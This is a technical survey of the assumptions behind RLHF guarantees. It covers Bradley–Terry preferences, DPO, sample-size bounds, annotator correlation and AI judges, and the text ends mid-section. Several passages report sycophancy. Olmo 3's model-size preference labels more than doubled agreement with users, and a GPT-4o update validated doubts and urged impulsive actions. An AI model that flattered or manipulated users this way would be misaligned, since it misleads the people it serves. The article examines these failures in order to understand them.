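# Assumptions of RLHF learning theory that fail in language-model practice

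## What a guarantee for RLHF promises and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers first use these judgments to fit a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt with a single number meant to express how good the answer is. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. RLHF became the usual way of turning a text predictor into an assistant after OpenAI published InstructGPT in 2022.

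Learning theorists have since proved guarantees for RLHF. Such a guarantee puts an upper bound, which holds with high probability, on how much worse the trained model's answers are than the best attainable ones, given n human comparisons. The proof requires assumptions about the people who compare answers, the answers they saw, the reward model and the training that follows. Applying the bound to an actual language model requires checking these assumptions against what developers do, and current practice differs considerably from the setting of the proofs.

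### The pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the standard account for statisticians. The process starts with a model that has finished pre-training on text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Theory treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and this first version serves as the reference policy. Developers draw prompts from a dataset and sample two or more answers to each, and annotators mark the answer they prefer. In an example the paper takes from the PRISM dataset, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources, and the label marks the second as preferred. Developers collect comparisons because people often find choosing between answers much easier than writing an ideal one.

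To build the reward model, developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a head that returns a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons. Next, they run a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of high-scoring answers and penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. They can then repeat the cycle with new comparisons of answers from the improved model.

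Open technical reports from 2025 and 2026 keep this outline but change many of the details. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open language model whose preference labels come from other models. According to the breakdown in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of its preference pairs match an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and the label depends only on which model wrote the answer. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more cover conversations of several turns. The Olmo developers also made rejected answers worse on purpose, because using better models to write the answers had brought no gain by itself, while a wide gap in quality between the two answers had. Sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user, more than doubled in the 7B model after this stage, and the pairs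 labelled by model size produced more of it than the GPT-judged pairs. The "true reward" behind such labels is whatever the rule or the judge favours, so a bound on the distance to that reward does not extend to what people want.

Other teams have changed the reward model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads the conversation and two candidate answers, reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores their helpfulness and ranks them. During training it compares every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. An answer's reward therefore depends on the other answers in its group, whereas the theory assumes it depends only on the prompt and the answer. The earlier *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), whose recipe *Nemotron-Cascade 2* largely follows, adds a bonus for answers shorter than the rest of the group. Its developers had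 seen the written reasoning get longer quickly, although the reward model read only the final answer.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) collects no comparisons. It uses an off-the-shelf open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score the answers that its own model produces during training. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, but the training does not use the labels in that dataset.

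When a program can check the answer, developers do not need a learned reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reserves the name RLHF for the classical setup and distinguishes it from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the policy receives a reward only for answers that pass a check. This works well for mathematics and for instructions with a checkable form, but not for tasks where checking is hard. In the tool-use runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward is the share of required criteria the model meets, with deductions for forbidden content and side effects, and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Theorems about estimating a reward from comparisons do not apply to such a stage, which involves no such estimation, but they remain relevant to stages that learn from pairs.

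### The preference model, the objective and DPO

Nearly every guarantee starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. The chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the observed comparisons most probable. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the formula also makes preferences transitive, so it cannot represent people who mostly prefer A to B,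 B to C and C to A.

The policy π is then trained to maximize a difference between reward and drift:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers, and π₀ is the reference policy. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the price of each nat. This problem has an exact solution:

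π⋆(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. For a language model, the sum covers every possible sequence of tokens, so Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, describe exact sampling from this policy as typically infeasible. PPO optimizes the same objective without computing Z(x) and produces an approximation of this policy.

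Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the exact solution in the other direction. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π⋆(y given x) / π₀(y given x)) + β · log Z(x).

In a Bradley–Terry comparison of two answers to the same prompt, the two Z terms cancel. Developers can therefore substitute β · log(π/π₀) for the reward and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with no reward model and no sampling during training. DPO still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption, and its substitution also relies on the form of the optimal policy. Raheja and Pochhi point out that nothing in the procedure enforces the KL constraint as training moves the policy toward that optimum.

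### A model theorem

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved the result that much later work builds on. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, credit it as the first finite-sample guarantee for policies trained by maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry with linear rewards, and they use its error bound in a setting with two groups of annotators.

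In this setting a whole answer counts as one action, and the reward is linear:

r(x, y) = θ⋆ · φ(x, y).

The feature map φ is a known function that turns a prompt and an answer into a list of d numbers, and θ⋆ is an unknown list of d weights. In a language model, φ would give the activations beneath the last layer, which Liu and colleagues put at 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B. As vectors, the feature lists have length at most L and the weights have length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. InstructGPT does not fit this description because, as Zhu and colleagues concede in a footnote, its φ "can be further trained in the reward learning step". They write that "for simplicity of theoretical analysis we assume in this paper that φ is fixed".

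Their first result concerns the reward model. For each comparison, take the difference between the two answers' features. A matrix Σ, the average of these differences multiplied by themselves, records the directions in which the compared answers differed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖ (measured by Σ) ≤ C · (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. The left-hand side has a plain meaning: it is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap, taken over the pairs that annotators compared. The curvature factor 1/γ, which the lemma gives as 2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB), comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. When two answers are far apart in reward, annotators nearly always pick the better one, and their labels carry little information about the size of the gap.

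A reward model with a small error on the compared pairs can still produce a poor policy, because the policy may choose answers unlike those pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of one prompt and four answers, whose true rewards are −0.9 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C and 0.1 for D. Annotators compare A with B n − 1 times, and B with C once. B is worse than C but has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If B wins, maximum likelihood gives a positive weight to a feature that A and B have and that C and D lack, and the policy picks A or B, at a loss of at least 1 against D. The proof multiplies 0.26 by a chance of one half that the other comparisons split roughly evenly, which gives an expected loss of 0.13 and hence the stated minimum of 0.1. More data of the same kind cannot repair this, because the extra comparisons are all between A and B, which share the misjudged feature.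 In simulations with n from 10 to 500, and 100 repetitions at each size, the reward model's error shrank as the lemma predicts while the policy stayed poor. Zhu and colleagues connect the example with overoptimization, the stage of training when the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls.

Pessimism removes the failure. Zhu and colleagues collect all weights within the error bound of θ̂ and value each policy at the worst reward that any of them assigns to it. In the example the markdown on A and B stays large, since only one comparison ever bore on their shared feature. The markdown on D shrinks as comparisons of A with B accumulate, because D's only feature is the one on which A and B differ. For the pessimistic policy in general, the expected loss against the best policy π⋆ is at most

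C · (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (average of φ(x, π⋆(x)) − v)‖.

The last factor, the coverage term, is large when the best policy's answers have features in directions along which the compared answers seldom differed. The baseline vector v is needed because comparisons give information only about differences between answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. They also add a small multiple of the identity to Σ to handle directions with no data, which adds a term under the root. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of π⋆, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

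They also prove a lower bound. If the coverage term can be as large as Λ, there is a feature map on which every method loses at least a constant times Λ · √(d/n) in the worst case. This confirms the roles of dimension, sample size and coverage, but not the curvature factor, because the hard cases in the proof fix B at 1.

Two gaps separate the theorem from practice. First, this form of pessimism can't be used directly with a neural network. Zhu and colleagues offer the KL penalty as a related heuristic, with their analysis as a rationale for it. Second, rewards are nonlinear in their parameters when the features are also trained, and the bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not vanish as n grows. They leave removing that term as an open problem.

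### What the bound comes to

With d = 4,096 features, n = 100,000 comparisons and rewards between −5 and 5, the square root of d/n is about 0.20, and the curvature factor in the lemma is 2 + e⁵ + e^(−5), or about 150. The bound is about 30 reward units, leaving out the constant C and setting the coverage term to 1. Rewards can differ by at most 10, so a policy that always chose the worst answer would satisfy the bound.

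The correct bound is larger than the lemma states. The lemma uses e^(LB), but its proof in the appendix uses e^(2LB), because the logistic curve depends on the gap between two rewards, which can reach 2LB. Latham and Moharrami restate the bound with the larger exponent. The curvature factor is then about 22,000 and the bound about 4,500 reward units. Reducing the bound to one unit would take about 93 million comparisons with the lemma's factor and about 2 trillion with the proof's. A coverage term of 1 is also a favourable choice, because for a single compared pair the corresponding quantity is typically √d, here 64, although averaging over prompts can lower it.

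Much of this excess arises because the bound has to cover the worst case, in which the informative comparisons are all between answers at opposite ends of the scale. Most real pairs are closer. The numbers still don't help anyone decide whether a given reward model is good enough, but the form of the expression shows how the bound depends on the number of comparisons and their coverage. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound if the coverage term stays the same. Along a direction in which the compared answers never differ, even a hundred times as many comparisons of the same kind add no information. A team can use this to plan its labelling budget without knowing C.

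### The assumptions and their tests

The proof also shows where each assumption is needed. At the true weights, the slope of the likelihood is a sum of label errors, one for each comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each error is zero on average, and independence lets the errors cancel as n grows. Realizability, the assumption that the model can represent the true reward, ensures that true weights exist. Fixed features keep d and Σ constant throughout fitting.

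Theorists still rely on these assumptions. Latham and Moharrami warn that fitting a linear head does not show that the true reward is linear, and that a reference policy can give every answer some probability and still cover the feature space poorly. They call exact computation of the KL-optimal policy a substantial assumption for open-ended text. Their analysis allows any comparison design fixed in advance, so it excludes later rounds whose answers depend on earlier labels.

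| Assumption | Pipeline step | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent annotators: each label is a separate draw from one shared preference | Collecting comparisons | Give the same pairs to several people and see whether disagreements follow the person |
| Bradley–Terry correctness: reward gaps alone set the chance of each choice | Collecting comparisons | Collect repeated labels on sets of three answers, look for cycles, and compare predicted with observed win rates |
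| Realizability: the reward model can represent the true reward | Fitting the reward model | Add data and parameters and see whether held-out error levels off above the noise in the labels |
| Fixed features: only the last layer learns | Fitting the reward model | Measure how far the activations beneath the last layer move during reward training |
| Known coverage: the compared answers represent those of the policy under judgment | Sampling answers | Sample answers from the trained policy and compute the coverage term for them |
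| Exact optimization: training reaches the policy in the theorem | Training the policy | For many answers to one prompt, check whether β · log(π/π₀) − r has the same value throughout |
| Single-round data: no label influences which pairs come later | Repeating the cycle | Trace in the data records whether a model trained on earlier labels wrote or selected later pairs |

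## Checking whether the labels are independent judgments of one reward

The assumption of independent annotators contains three claims. The first is that errors in different comparisons are unrelated, so they cancel as comparisons accumulate. The second is that all annotators judge by the same reward. The third is that each label reflects a preference the annotator actually has, rather than a guess or a reaction to the question's wording. A dataset can meet one of these conditions and fail the others, so each needs its own test.

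Fitting the reward model in the usual way does not reveal whether the labels are independent judgments of one reward. In Liu and colleagues' formula, each comparison contributes one term, which contains the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not who made it. The formula therefore treats ten thousand comparisons by one person the same as one comparison each by ten thousand people.

### Labels from one ranking or one person

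The way labels are collected can make them dependent. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI asked each InstructGPT labeler to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. These pairs are not separate judgments, because in a ranking of nine answers the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. A labeler who misreads the best answer and ranks it last gets eight pairs wrong. Since nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, the ranking holds at most 18.5 bits of information, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 independent choices.

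OpenAI's researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each of the K answers to a prompt appears in K−1 pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same text up to eight times. They then put all pairs from a prompt into a single training step and divided the loss by the number of pairs. The overfitting stopped, accuracy on validation data improved considerably, and training took less computation because the model processed each answer only once.

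This remedy fixes the training but does not make the pairs independent. The reward-model dataset had about 33,000 training prompts with 6 to 36 pairs each, or between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The bound of Zhu and colleagues is 2.4 to 6 times smaller if n is the number of pairs than if n is the number of prompts. Using the number of prompts, which counts each ranking once, is somewhat too strict because a ranking holds more information than one comparison, but it is the safer choice.

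Labels on different prompts can also depend on each other when the same person gives them. Suppose each annotator provides m labels, and the errors in any two labels by the same person have correlation ρ. The effective sample size is then

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independent labels whose average would vary as much as the average of the n labels. Suppose 20 people each provide 5,000 labels, with a correlation of 0.02, which is too small to notice by reading through a person's work. The denominator is about 101, so the 100,000 labels are worth about 990 independent ones.

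| Annotators | Labels from each | Total labels | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 990 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 995 |
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 9,100 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 50,500 |

If the same 20 people produce twice as many labels, the effective number of labels rises by five. With an assumed correlation of 0.02, it cannot exceed 20/0.02, or 1,000, however many labels they produce. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors for its demonstrations, comparisons and main evaluations. If they had split the 33,000 rankings equally, each would have produced about 825, and the same correlation would make the dataset equivalent to about 1,900 independent rankings.

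The formula applies to an average, but a reward model estimates many weights, and some lose more information than others. In the likelihood, each label error multiplies the difference between the two answers' features. If the form places answers at random, an annotator who tends to click on the left-hand answer pushes the weights in a different direction each time and the effects largely cancel, but an annotator who likes long answers pushes the weight on length the same way in every comparison. The effective sample size may therefore be near 1,000 for length while it stays close to 100,000 for a feature on which annotators have no personal preferences. If every feature were affected as much as length, the square root of d/n in the earlier example with 4,096 features would rise from 0.20 to about 2.0, making the whole bound ten times larger.

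### Disagreement between annotators

The theorem allows some disagreement, since Bradley–Terry annotators who share a reward still sometimes pick the worse answer. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI compares these rates with earlier work on summarization, where researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement was lower in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, where people chose the best of four texts. The researchers agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summarization.

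People also differ in how they use the rating form. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual experts judging aesthetic quality chose option A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons and declared ties in zero to 25.7%. They differed more when they gave scores, with means from 2.30 to 3.65 and between 10% and 81% of scores at either end of the five-point scale. This supports using comparisons rather than scores, as the theory does, because a harsh scorer and a generous one can still choose the same answer from a pair.

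An agreement rate alone is weak evidence of whether annotators share a reward. If they do share one, and each independently has an 84% chance of picking the better answer in every pair, two of them will agree about 73% of the time, which is close to the rate for InstructGPT. Two annotators would agree just as often if 84% of people always preferred one answer and 16% always preferred the other, without error. Collecting more labels would average out the errors in the first case, but in the second it would only measure the size of the majority.

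Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two answers cannot separate these cases. They also allow for annotators who have no preference and choose only because the form requires it, which they model as tossing a fair coin. Their model describes each comparison with three quantities:

- μ, the average preference, between −1 and 1, so that the first answer wins with probability (1 + μ)/2;
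- τ, the lasting disagreement, which is the variance between people in their average choice;
- α, the share of responses with no preference behind them.

The labels determine μ but are consistent with every combination of τ and α that satisfies α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². When each answer wins half the time, everyone may be choosing erratically, two equal camps may hold opposite views, or nobody may have a view. The labels look the same in all three cases, no matter how many a team collects. Any test that uses only these labels to tell two such cases apart has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them.

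Asking the same person to make the same comparison twice resolves part of the ambiguity. Under the model, the rate at which different people disagree minus the rate at which people contradict themselves equals τ/2. Different InstructGPT labelers disagreed 27.4% of the time. If labelers contradicted themselves on 15% of repeated comparisons, the remaining 12.4 points, a little under half of the disagreement, would come from lasting differences between people. If they contradicted themselves 27.4% of the time, there would be no lasting differences. The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's views. If labelers remember their first choice and repeat it, the calculation will overestimate lasting disagreement.

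Measuring τ for a single comparison takes far more data than any team will collect. For a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the paper's guarantee requires about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 single labels on that one comparison. But the same identity holds for averages over a dataset, which makes it practical to use. A thousand repeats spread across many comparisons would estimate a contradiction rate of 15% to within about two points, if they come from enough different people. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data generated to match the model.

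A similar limit applies to hidden types of annotator, such as people who want brief answers and people who want thorough ones. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that pairwise choices do not identify such types and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations, because the divided one produces two orders and the random one produces all six. InstructGPT's rankings contained this kind of information, but fitting a single reward to the separate pairs does not use it.

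Hidden types matter because the labels do not record how strongly each group feels. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people slightly prefer the second answer (reward 1, against 0.5 for the first), and 10% find it offensive (reward −10, against 0.5). The second answer has the lower average reward, −0.1 against 0.5, yet it wins 56% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. How to interpret a single reward fitted to such a population is a question about the Bradley–Terry model.

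Whether a developer should want annotators to agree depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or decide with authority on behalf of a population. High agreement is a good sign in the first two roles. It is the wrong target when annotators represent a population whose views differ, because selecting them for agreement would remove the differences that the developer meant to measure.

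The intended standard can change within one project, as it did for InstructGPT. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A theorem about the training labels would bound the distance to the helpfulness standard, not to the one used in evaluation. The labelers also received the same training and asked questions in a shared chat room. This can make their judgments more consistent, but a mistaken instruction then affects everyone's labels in the same way.

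### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. When asked the same political question months later, many give an answer unrelated to their first. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF data contain many such responses, especially on questions of value. They examine PRISM, in which people score answers from various language models, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Both analyses use ratings of single items, whereas the theorems concern choices between two answers.

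The researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms. However, the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs. Both PRISM percentages can be right only if annotators with many similar pairs were more consistent than those with few, so the median alone overstates the inconsistency.

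In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. The search covered only differences of at least 15 points, so these cases illustrate kinds of instability but don't show how common it is. The PluriHarms analysis also includes consistent ratings. It covers three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, and ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 observations. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

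The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification of 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The filter compares each annotator's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Three language models first sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For every annotator who rated at least five prompts in a theme, the researchers divide the variance of those ratings by the variance of random sets of the same size from that person's ratings. They then split the annotators at the median ratio.

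The ratio measures how well a prompt's theme explains a person's ratings, which is only indirect evidence of how stable their views are. Someone who rates every weapons prompt at 90 and every privacy prompt at 20 gets a low ratio, while someone who separates dangerous requests from harmless ones within a theme gets a ratio closer to 1. The second person counts as less consistent under the filter but may not have contradicted themselves.

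The 13.19 points are how much more harmful the more consistent half of the annotators rated the prompts, on average, than the less consistent half did. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by half of that, about 6.6 points. The appendix describes simulated panels of five annotators that classify prompts by majority vote at a threshold of 50. Drawing the panels from only the more consistent half, instead of the full pool, changed the classification of 17 prompts, and drawing them from only the less consistent half changed 11. The appendix does not explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts. Using a random half of the annotators would also change the classification of some prompts near the threshold, but the appendix does not report how many.

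More inconsistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65), so the choice of annotators shifts the labels in a particular direction. Random error around a common reward would not produce that pattern. The results do not show that the labels left after filtering out inconsistent annotators are closer to the truth, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

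Unstable choices are sometimes harmless to the theorem. If nobody has a preference between two greetings, random labels correctly lead the model to give them about the same reward. Unstable choices cause errors when some annotators have a preference and others guess. Suppose a reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of being chosen, but 30% of the labels are random guesses. The better answer is then chosen only 66% of the time, and a reward model fitted to these labels estimates a gap of about 0.67. If guessing is more common on unfamiliar topics, the model will understate differences in quality on those topics, and more labels of the same kind will not correct the error.

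An annotator can also have a firm preference that depends on something outside the two answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. Someone who believes the trained car will drive perfectly prefers the short road, while someone who expects mistakes prefers the long one. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about the system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The theory and examples concern sequences of actions, so the size of the effect for chatbot answers remains uncertain. Still, if labelling instructions describe the model, that description can shift all the annotators' labels together.

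### AI judges and user feedback

The error in an average label has three parts. Error that is independent in each label shrinks as the number of labels grows. Error that a labeler makes consistently shrinks only as the number of labelers grows. Error shared by all labelers does not shrink with more labels or more labelers. Developers who use AI models to label data often rely on very few models, so one model's errors can affect the whole dataset.

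When one model labels everything, m equals n in the formula for effective sample size, and the result cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.02, any number of labels is equivalent to at most 50 independent ones. This limit treats the model as one draw from many possible judges, so it reflects how much the result depends on the choice of judge. For a theorem about that particular judge's preferences, the effective sample size could still be n.

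Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. To assign harm themes, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the labels on which GPT-4.1, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-Chat all agreed. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no decisions. If their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong on 0.8% of decisions, and about 1.5% of their unanimous labels are wrong. If they all make the same errors, 20% of the unanimous labels are wrong and the extra judges add nothing. Models that learned from similar text, or from each other's output, are likely to fall between these extremes. We can't tell where from how often they agree, because shared errors and correct answers both raise agreement.

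Consistency does not show that a judge is sound either. The Olmo 3 rule of always preferring the larger model's answer would pass any test that repeats items, even though its labels led to sycophancy.

User feedback, by contrast, comes from very many people, with little control over what they are judging. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw the update on April 28. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", namely the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI adds that the changes in the update weakened the influence of its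 primary reward signal.

With so many users, errors particular to one person should largely cancel. A liking for agreement that many users share does not cancel, and a larger sample only measures it more precisely. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer at that moment, not whether the answer served them well. OpenAI's explanation refers to several changes together, so the episode does not establish how much the buttons contributed on their own. It does show that adding a plentiful and often useful source of labels can move the reward away from what the developer intended.

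### Tests to run on a dataset

To run any of the tests below after the labels have been collected, a team first needs every comparison to have identifiers for its annotator, prompt and labelling session.

Giving annotators some items twice shows how often they contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a different session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. For someone who is consistent 80% of the time, however, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to identify an annotator who is guessing but not to rank the others. With the 100 repeats per annotator in their example,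 the margin falls to about 8 points. Swapping the order of the two answers on some repeats also shows whether an annotator tends to choose by position.

Some comparisons should go to several people, so that the team can subtract the rate at which people contradict themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other. The difference estimates the lasting disagreement. Measuring how often each annotator agrees with the others on the same items shows whether the disagreement comes from a few people or from the whole group. Training the reward model on some annotators' labels and testing it on other annotators' labels shows whether it has learned personal tastes. If accuracy is clearly lower for the new annotators on comparable prompts, either the labels do not come from one shared reward or the dataset has too few annotators to estimate it.

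Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting annotators decline to choose, because this reveals how often they have no preference. But *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports that the experts who declared more ties also agreed less with the consensus, and suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. Offering the option on a small part of the dataset gives an estimate of how often annotators have no preference while losing few labels.

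Error bars should account for labels that share an annotator or a prompt. To account for shared annotators, a team draws a random sample of annotators with replacement, keeps all the labels from each person it draws, and recomputes the result. The spread of results over many such samples gives the error bar. Sampling whole prompts in the same way accounts for rankings and for repeated labels on one prompt. To allow for both, the team adds the two variances and subtracts the variance it gets from sampling groups of labels that share both an annotator and a prompt. Comparing the new error bar with the ordinary one also gives the effective sample size without any assumption about ρ. If the new error bar is three times as wide, the dataset measures that result only as precisely as one ninth as many independent labels would. With only 20 annotators, the new error bar is a rough estimate and tends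 to be too narrow.

Checks that measure variation between judges don't work when a single AI judge supplies all the labels. Asking a deterministic model the same question again returns the same label and reveals nothing about its errors. A team can instead reverse the order of the answers, reword the judging instructions, and have a second model from a different developer label a sample. The team still needs a sample of human labels to detect errors that both models share. That sample should include the kinds of answer the team suspects the judge favours, such as long or flattering ones.

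## Checking whether one score per answer explains the choices

If a team has enough labels to know exactly how often people choose each answer over each other answer, it can check the Bradley–Terry model on any three answers, because under the model two reward gaps determine all three choice rates. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. If the third rate is different, no reward reproduces all three rates.

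The choices can depart from the model in several ways. People may prefer the answers in the order of the fitted rewards, but more or less strongly than the model predicts. The fitted reward may put the answers in an order that a majority rejects. If the majority's choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, no reward can match the majority on every pair. Collecting more labels does not help, because maximum likelihood converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues does not apply because there are no true weights for the estimate to approach.

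### Right order, wrong strengths

Suppose A beats B in 90% of comparisons and B beats C in 90%, but A beats C in only 75%. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates imply that A beats C with odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. With the same number of comparisons for each pair, maximum likelihood places A 1.1 reward units above B and B 1.1 above C. These scores predict rates of 75% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 90% for A over C. They rank the answers correctly, but each predicted rate is wrong by 15 points, and collecting more labels would not reduce the error.

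No group of people who each hold a consistent ranking could produce these rates. A ranking of three answers can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the shares of people who agree with them can add up to at most 200%, but here they add up to 205%. People must be judging different pairs by different standards, perhaps by whichever feature differs most between the two answers.

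Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers requires only the correct order, but a policy trained with a KL penalty also responds to the size of the reward gaps, so the wrong strengths affect it. With β = 1, the fitted rewards triple the odds of A against B, but matching the 90% win rate would require multiplying them by nine. The fitted rewards multiply the odds of A against C by nine, but matching the 75% win rate would require only tripling them. Changing β cannot correct both errors, because one gap is too small and the other too large. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a distribution over answers can match every pairwise choice rate only when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

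### Wrong order and the Borda count

Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A majority prefers A to each rival, which makes A the Condorcet winner in social choice theory. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward still ranks B first.

| Pair | People's choices, 90–90–75 example | Fitted model | People's choices, 55–55–95 example | Fitted model |
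|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 75% | 55% | 39% |
| B over C | 90% | 75% | 95% | 79% |
| A over C | 75% | 90% | 55% | 71% |

People who each rank the answers consistently can still produce the 55–55–95 rates. For example, 50% might rank them A > B > C, 5% A > C > B, and 45% B > C > A. Then 55% of people like A best and 45% like it least, while only 5% put B last.

The reason for the wrong order lies in how maximum likelihood works. At the best fit, the win rates that the model predicts for an answer against its rivals have the same sum as the observed ones. If we add one half to both sums, for an imaginary comparison of the answer with itself, the predicted sum becomes the same increasing function of the reward for every answer. The answer with the larger observed sum therefore gets the higher reward. This sum is the answer's Borda count:

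Borda count of y = sum of P(y over z) over all rivals z.

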